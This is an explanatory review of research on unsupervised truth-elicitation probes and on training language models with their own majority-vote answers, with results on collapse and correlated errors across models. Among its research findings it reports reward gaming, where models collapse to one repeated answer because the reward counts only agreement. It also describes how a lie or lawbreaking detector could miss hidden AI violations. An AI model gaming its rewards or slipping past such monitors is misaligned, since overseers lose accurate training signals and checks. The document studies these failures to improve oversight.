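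The next test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement is labeled as accurate or inaccurate and as left-wing or right-wing, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's labels still matched leaning better.

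Political leaning was easier to find than accuracy, perhaps because a small model does not know whether many of these statements are accurate. But combinations of many principal-component probes followed accuracy more than leaning, so the activations contained at least some information about accuracy.

The same thing happened with online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. Changing the question was not enough to change the feature these methods found.

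### Confidence about questions of value

Burns's test for telling human opinion from a model's own belief relies on confidence being a sign of knowledge. Canavan and colleagues checked this by mixing solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims about values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They treated the political claims as having no objectively correct answer, so a good method should give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims.

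They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

where the mixture contains equal shares of mathematics and politics. If every political claim gets the same score, halfway between those for correct and incorrect solutions, the result can reach 100%. If the scores for politics are spread out exactly like those for mathematics, it is 50%. A result of 60% means that the political scores vary two thirds as much as the mathematical ones, provided the two averages are the same.

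Every unsupervised method scored below 60%, as did the probes trained on easy labelled examples, even though some of the unsupervised methods were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. Contrast-consistent search largely learned to tell mathematics from politics, partly because two such different datasets had been mixed. Bootstrapping failed in a more revealing way, by marking all the politically liberal answers as correct (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*).

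Liberal opinions fit together, so examples of some make the others easier to predict. The surveys suggest that conservative opinions would also have formed a predictable set if the prompt had asked for them. The model probably produced the liberal set because it was more salient in its training. Its confidence in those answers is not evidence that they are true.

### Training sets that are mostly true or mostly false

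Most tests of these methods use equal numbers of true and false claims. Real data is often unbalanced, and nobody can balance it without knowing which claims are true.

Contrast-consistent search should have trouble with this because of how it prepares its data. If every solution in the training set is correct, the "true" version of each prompt is always right and the "false" version is always wrong. Subtracting the average activation for each version then removes much of the difference between right and wrong, along with the difference between the words "true" and "false".

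Canavan and colleagues found this effect on GSM8K. Contrast-consistent search and the principal-component method both did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were. By the same argument, both methods should also do worse when all the solutions are incorrect, but they did at least as well as with balanced data. This surprised the researchers, and they did not explain it. A developer therefore cannot assume that an unbalanced training set is harmful or that it is safe.

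### Combining probes and adding easy examples

One of the two remedies Canavan and colleagues tried was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some had found the truth. In one version, they flipped a new probe's answers unless it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples. But all the probes read the same model, so if political leaning is salient in its activations, many of them may agree because they detect that rather than the truth.

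The other remedy used correct labels from a much easier task, deciding whether one number is larger than another. The researchers trained some probes on these labels alone and others on the labels combined with the loss for contrast-consistent search. They also weighted the probes in a group according to their scores on the easy task, so that a probe that scored 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one that scored 0.6.

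Labels from an easy task should help exclude features that have nothing to do with truth, such as punctuation. They are less useful for excluding a feature that agrees with truth on easy questions. For example, almost everybody knows which of two numbers is larger, so the human simulator would score perfectly on that task.

Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Combining principal-component probes overcame political leaning in the fact-checking data, but it did not make the methods find sexual explicitness instead of toxicity in the online comments. Bootstrapping did better on the comments but followed political leaning in the fact-checking data. A developer without correct labels would not know which remedy to use for a new dataset.

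### Failures that nobody would notice

The researchers could see all these failures because they had an answer key. Without one, little would have looked wrong, because a rival belief system can also do well on the scores developers would use to monitor the method. A probe that reads political leaning can give confident answers that are perfectly consistent under negation, and a set of liberal opinions can have high mutual predictability.

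Comparing several methods would not reliably reveal the problem either. If their answers differ, at least some must be wrong, but in the fact-checking data nearly all followed political leaning. Anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would have become more confident in the wrong labels.

Developers can test a method on questions that people can answer, such as those in GSM8K, but good results there do not guarantee good results on other questions. If the human labels contain mistakes, a method that reports human opinion can even score higher than one that reports the truth.

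The risk is greatest when people cannot check the answers, which is the situation these methods were designed for. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. If the method had learned to detect what looks illegal to a person, it would catch the obvious violations and classify the hidden ones as legal. Investigators who reviewed only the cases it flagged would find it nearly always right.

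## Training a model on its own majority answer

A simple way to label a question without an answer key is to ask one model the question many times and take its most common answer. Developers can return that answer to the user or train the model to give it more often. Each sample is comparable to a witness's testimony, but all the samples come from the same parameters.

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, and each voter is independently right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

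C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 such voters the figure is about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula for votes among a model's own answers, on the assumption that each is independently right more than half the time.

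### What more samples can find

Samples are independent once we fix the model and the question. But p, the probability that a sample is correct, varies between questions and is the same for every sample on a given question. As the number of samples grows, the majority answer becomes almost certainly right on questions where p is above 0.5 and almost certainly wrong where it is below.

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and are right 60% of the time on average. The first is right 65% of the time on 80 of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 20. The second is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. With enough samples per question, taking the majority answer raises the first model's accuracy to 80% and lowers the second's to 50%. The benefit depends on how many questions the model usually answers correctly, which can't be determined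 from average accuracy alone.

When wrong answers are spread across many options, the right one can win with much less than half the votes, as it did in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues with experts who each knew 20% of the facts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority. The sample may be too small to identify the model's most common answer, which more sampling can fix, or that answer may itself be wrong, in which case more sampling doesn't help.

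Majority voting suits arithmetic because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique, sampling 40 worked solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. This improved arithmetic accuracy in all four models tested, and raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

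### Rewarding the majority answer

Voting at answer time leaves the model unchanged. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues used the vote for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains on the questions of a test without seeing the answers:

1. Draw 64 answers to a question from the current model.
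2. Treat the most common final answer as the correct one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest.
4. Use 32 of these answers and their rewards to adjust the model's parameters, then repeat with the adjusted model.

The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. The first three tests are mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

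| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Llama 3.1 8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

The gains in mathematics are large, especially for the model that specialises in it, while the changes on GPQA are small. This may be partly because GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers are more likely to coincide.

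Training can also make a model more accurate than its original majority vote. After training, a smaller Qwen model's single answers on AMC were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority answers had been before training. Zuo and colleagues point out that the labels improve as the model does, but this does not explain how the majority answer to a question changes from wrong to right.

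Part of the proposed explanation is that a reward can be correct even when the label is wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When the label is wrong, most other wrong answers still differ from it, so they correctly receive no reward.

That 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's answers, or about 11 in 64. Suppose those 11 are wrong, 5 of the others are right, and the remaining 48 are wrong in other ways. The 48 correctly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are accurate. Yet every positive reward goes to a wrong answer and the 5 right answers get nothing, so training on this question alone would reinforce the mistake.

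### How wrong labels can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes the improvement to the combined effect of many questions. Each training step adds up the parameter changes from a batch of questions and applies the total. In the models measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the resulting change in the answer to that question. The rest came from the other questions in the batch.

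The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the parameters in a common direction. Suppose 30 questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each pushes with a strength of 1. Their combined push has a strength of about √30, or 5.5, if the directions are unrelated, and 30 if they are the same. The useful signal from correct labels has a shared direction, so it grows in proportion to the size of the batch and soon outweighs errors that have no shared direction.

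To test this, Wilson and colleagues started with correct rewards and reversed some of them. In one version they chose the rewards at random. In the other they followed a rule, reversing the rewards for the longest correct and the shortest incorrect solutions. They then compared the direction of the expected update with the direction that fully correct rewards would give, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. (The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

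| Rewards reversed | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors did not change the direction of the update, but the same number of systematic errors eventually reversed it. Majority-vote rewards scored 0.997 on this scale because their errors were about as unrelated to one another as random rewards are. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

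The improvement carried over to problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling would produce by chance. Training on correct answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on majority answers.

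These results come from mathematics, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to do worse where people widely share misconceptions. Earlier evidence from Joshi and colleagues supports this. When they fine-tuned a model on false answers to some TruthfulQA questions, it gave far more false answers to other, largely unrelated ones. Wrong labels on questions about arthritis and broken mirrors may thus both push a model towards repeating what people commonly say. If so, a larger batch would not remove the error.

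### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Even in mathematics, the gains often do not last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on about 17,000 contest problems with majority rewards. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then its accuracy on other tests collapsed while its reward jumped. By the end, it produced nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

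That behaviour maximises the training reward, because the reward depends only on agreement and a model that answers "0" to everything always agrees with itself. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at the peak, which developers can find with a small set of labelled questions.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the reward does to a single question. Let P be the probability of the majority answer. If an update went all the way to its optimum, the new odds would be

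P/(1 − P) × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. This has the same form as Bayes's theorem, with e^(1/β) in place of a likelihood ratio, but no new evidence has come in. If the factor is 2 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.4, five updates raise it to 0.96, whether it is right or wrong. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction.

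An experiment on 25 separate problems is consistent with this, although it rewarded confidence instead of agreement. Training strengthened the model's original preference on 22 problems and changed whether its most probable answer was right on only three.

Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting that He and colleagues tried, using majority voting and four other rewards based on the model's own outputs. Their most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems mattered more than these settings. Over 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell.

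One of their results is hard to interpret. They picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and training on these still improved its scores on other tests. The model cannot have learned correct answers from those labels. One explanation, cited by He and colleagues, is that early gains in such training come from learning the right output format. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models, which both groups trained, can benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the gains from majority rewards may therefore not depend on the majority being right.

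Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of why larger training sets collapse. Some parameters affect every answer in the same way, for example by favouring a particular number. Every problem contributes to these shared parameters, whereas a parameter specific to one problem changes only when training reaches that problem. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, which leaves more time for a shared preference to grow. In a simplified model with two possible answers, collapse begins at about

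N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

problems. Here δ is the size of the initial random push towards one answer, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

Because the model shares parameters across questions, correct labels on some questions can repair wrong majorities on others, as Wilson and colleagues found, but one empty preference can also spread to every question. They studied only short runs, but errors from successive steps were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

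A model can also settle on a wrong answer to a question long before a general collapse. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on 1,792 settled questions, and the leading answer never changed on any of them. The outcome can depend on luck in the first few votes. In a simulation where the two leading answers started close together, the one in second place won 30% of the time.

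The benefit also depends on what a model knows beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority rewards helped only models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model trained on science questions improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. A general Llama model started to benefit after fine-tuning on worked reasoning that led to correct answers, which gave it outside information before the majority voting began.

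### Remedies for collapse

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses the model's answers to rephrased versions of each question. In its experiments, the accuracy of majority votes fell sharply during training with the ordinary method but remained stable with this one. Rephrasing should expose answers that depend on the wording, but it is less likely to expose a misconception, since a model that associates knuckle-cracking with arthritis will probably do so however the question is worded.

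*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check by giving more weight to answers confirmed by a tool. In its tests, wrong majorities became much more common as questions got harder, and the added weight overturned some of them. In related work, He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. When the model rewarded itself for solutions that passed its own check, its accuracy continued to improve, and the early drop in the accuracy of the rewards reversed. Most claims about health or history have no similarly easy check.

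### Training for factual accuracy

For longer texts such as biographies, the vote has to be on individual claims, because no two texts will match word for word. Suppose a model writes that a scholar was born in 1921. A developer can ask the model for the birth year twenty times and count how often it gives 1921, then do the same for every other claim in the text. The developer can then train the model to prefer texts whose claims it repeats consistently.

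*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) introduced a training signal of this kind, which uses the model's own uncertainty instead of a reference text. Fine-tuning on this signal reliably reduced false facts in the model's writing, as did a version that checked claims against outside sources. *FLAME* (2024) found that two stages of fine-tuning for factual accuracy each increased truthful answers on TruthfulQA. That result supports factuality training in general but provides little evidence about self-agreement.

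Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The procedure is to draw several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

entropy = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + ...)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group. If ten answers about an obscure scholar's birthplace name Leeds four times, York three times, Hull twice and Derby once, the entropy is 1.85 bits. This is a good reason to suspect that the model is inventing the answer. If all ten name Leeds in different sentences, the entropy is zero.

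Semantic entropy is also zero if ten answers all say, in different words, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It can detect invented answers because they tend to differ from one attempt to the next, but a misconception stored in the model's parameters comes out the same every time. He and colleagues list a training method that rewards each answer according to the share of samples with the same meaning. This lowers the entropy by design, so low entropy after training is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer.

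### Do different models make different mistakes?

Polling models from several companies may not restore the independence that samples from one model lack, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

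Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that when developers use one model to grade another, the grader tends to overrate models weaker than itself because it marks their shared mistakes as correct.

How reliable an agreed answer is depends on how hard the question is. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, and give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. Both are right with probability 0.49, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054, so an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. On harder questions, where each is right only 30% of the time, both are right with probability 0.09 and give the same wrong answer with probability 0.294. An answer they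 agree on is then right 23% of the time, compared with 30% for one model alone.

Newer studies find similar or stronger overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since picking the best model requires an answer key. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so this result would not support the paper's conclusion that the group collectively "knows" the answers.

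For numerical estimates, researchers can express the overlap as an effective number of independent sources. If the errors of n equally accurate sources have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent sources. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Estimates from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 models were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7. Unlike Kim and colleagues, this study found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

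*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the same formula makes the three models equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is therefore fair only if both figures were calculated in the same way.

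Shared training data is one likely cause. Companies train their models on many of the same web pages, so a misconception that is common on the web can reach all of them. Their agreement is then less convincing, as it is with witnesses who share a source. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer to a difficult science question, each usually repeated it across most of its own samples. That pattern fits shared biases from training, but it would also appear if the answer key was wrong, and the comparison covered only 46 questions. The study of rough estimates flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, and removing them hardly changed the shared error.

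### Does truth-seeking transfer?

All these methods reward a model for answers it already tends to give. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, part of the series *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, asks whether models can instead learn to question their own beliefs. In its example, a user in 1543 asks a chatbot trained on church texts about Copernicus's new theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The chatbot can honestly report that the theory is false, because its training has led it to believe so. A majority vote over its answers would give the same answer. By the post's definition, a truth-seeking model would compare the theory with astronomical observations and consider that it might be right.

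The researchers identified seven ways of failing to seek the truth, including repeating common wisdom, favouring conclusions that fit prior beliefs, avoiding anything that might offend, and holding inconsistent beliefs. They found potentially useful measures for six of the seven. They then trained models to do better on one measure and tested those models on others.

The improvements transferred very little. Training on one measure was useless or harmful for the others about half the time. Transfer was significant in only two cases: training for consistency on conceptual questions also reduced conceptual confusion, and training for accurate forecasts also made forecasts more consistent. Training on other measures never made forecasts more accurate, so in these tests a model could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

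The researchers call the study a starting point, not a conclusive result, and several of their measures rely on a language model as the judge. They also report a more hopeful finding, that a model did much better on different measures in different subjects when they rewarded it for mentioning the considerations people had raised about a question, whatever conclusion it reached. The gain seems to have come mainly from generating more considerations, with no obvious improvement in how well the model judged them.
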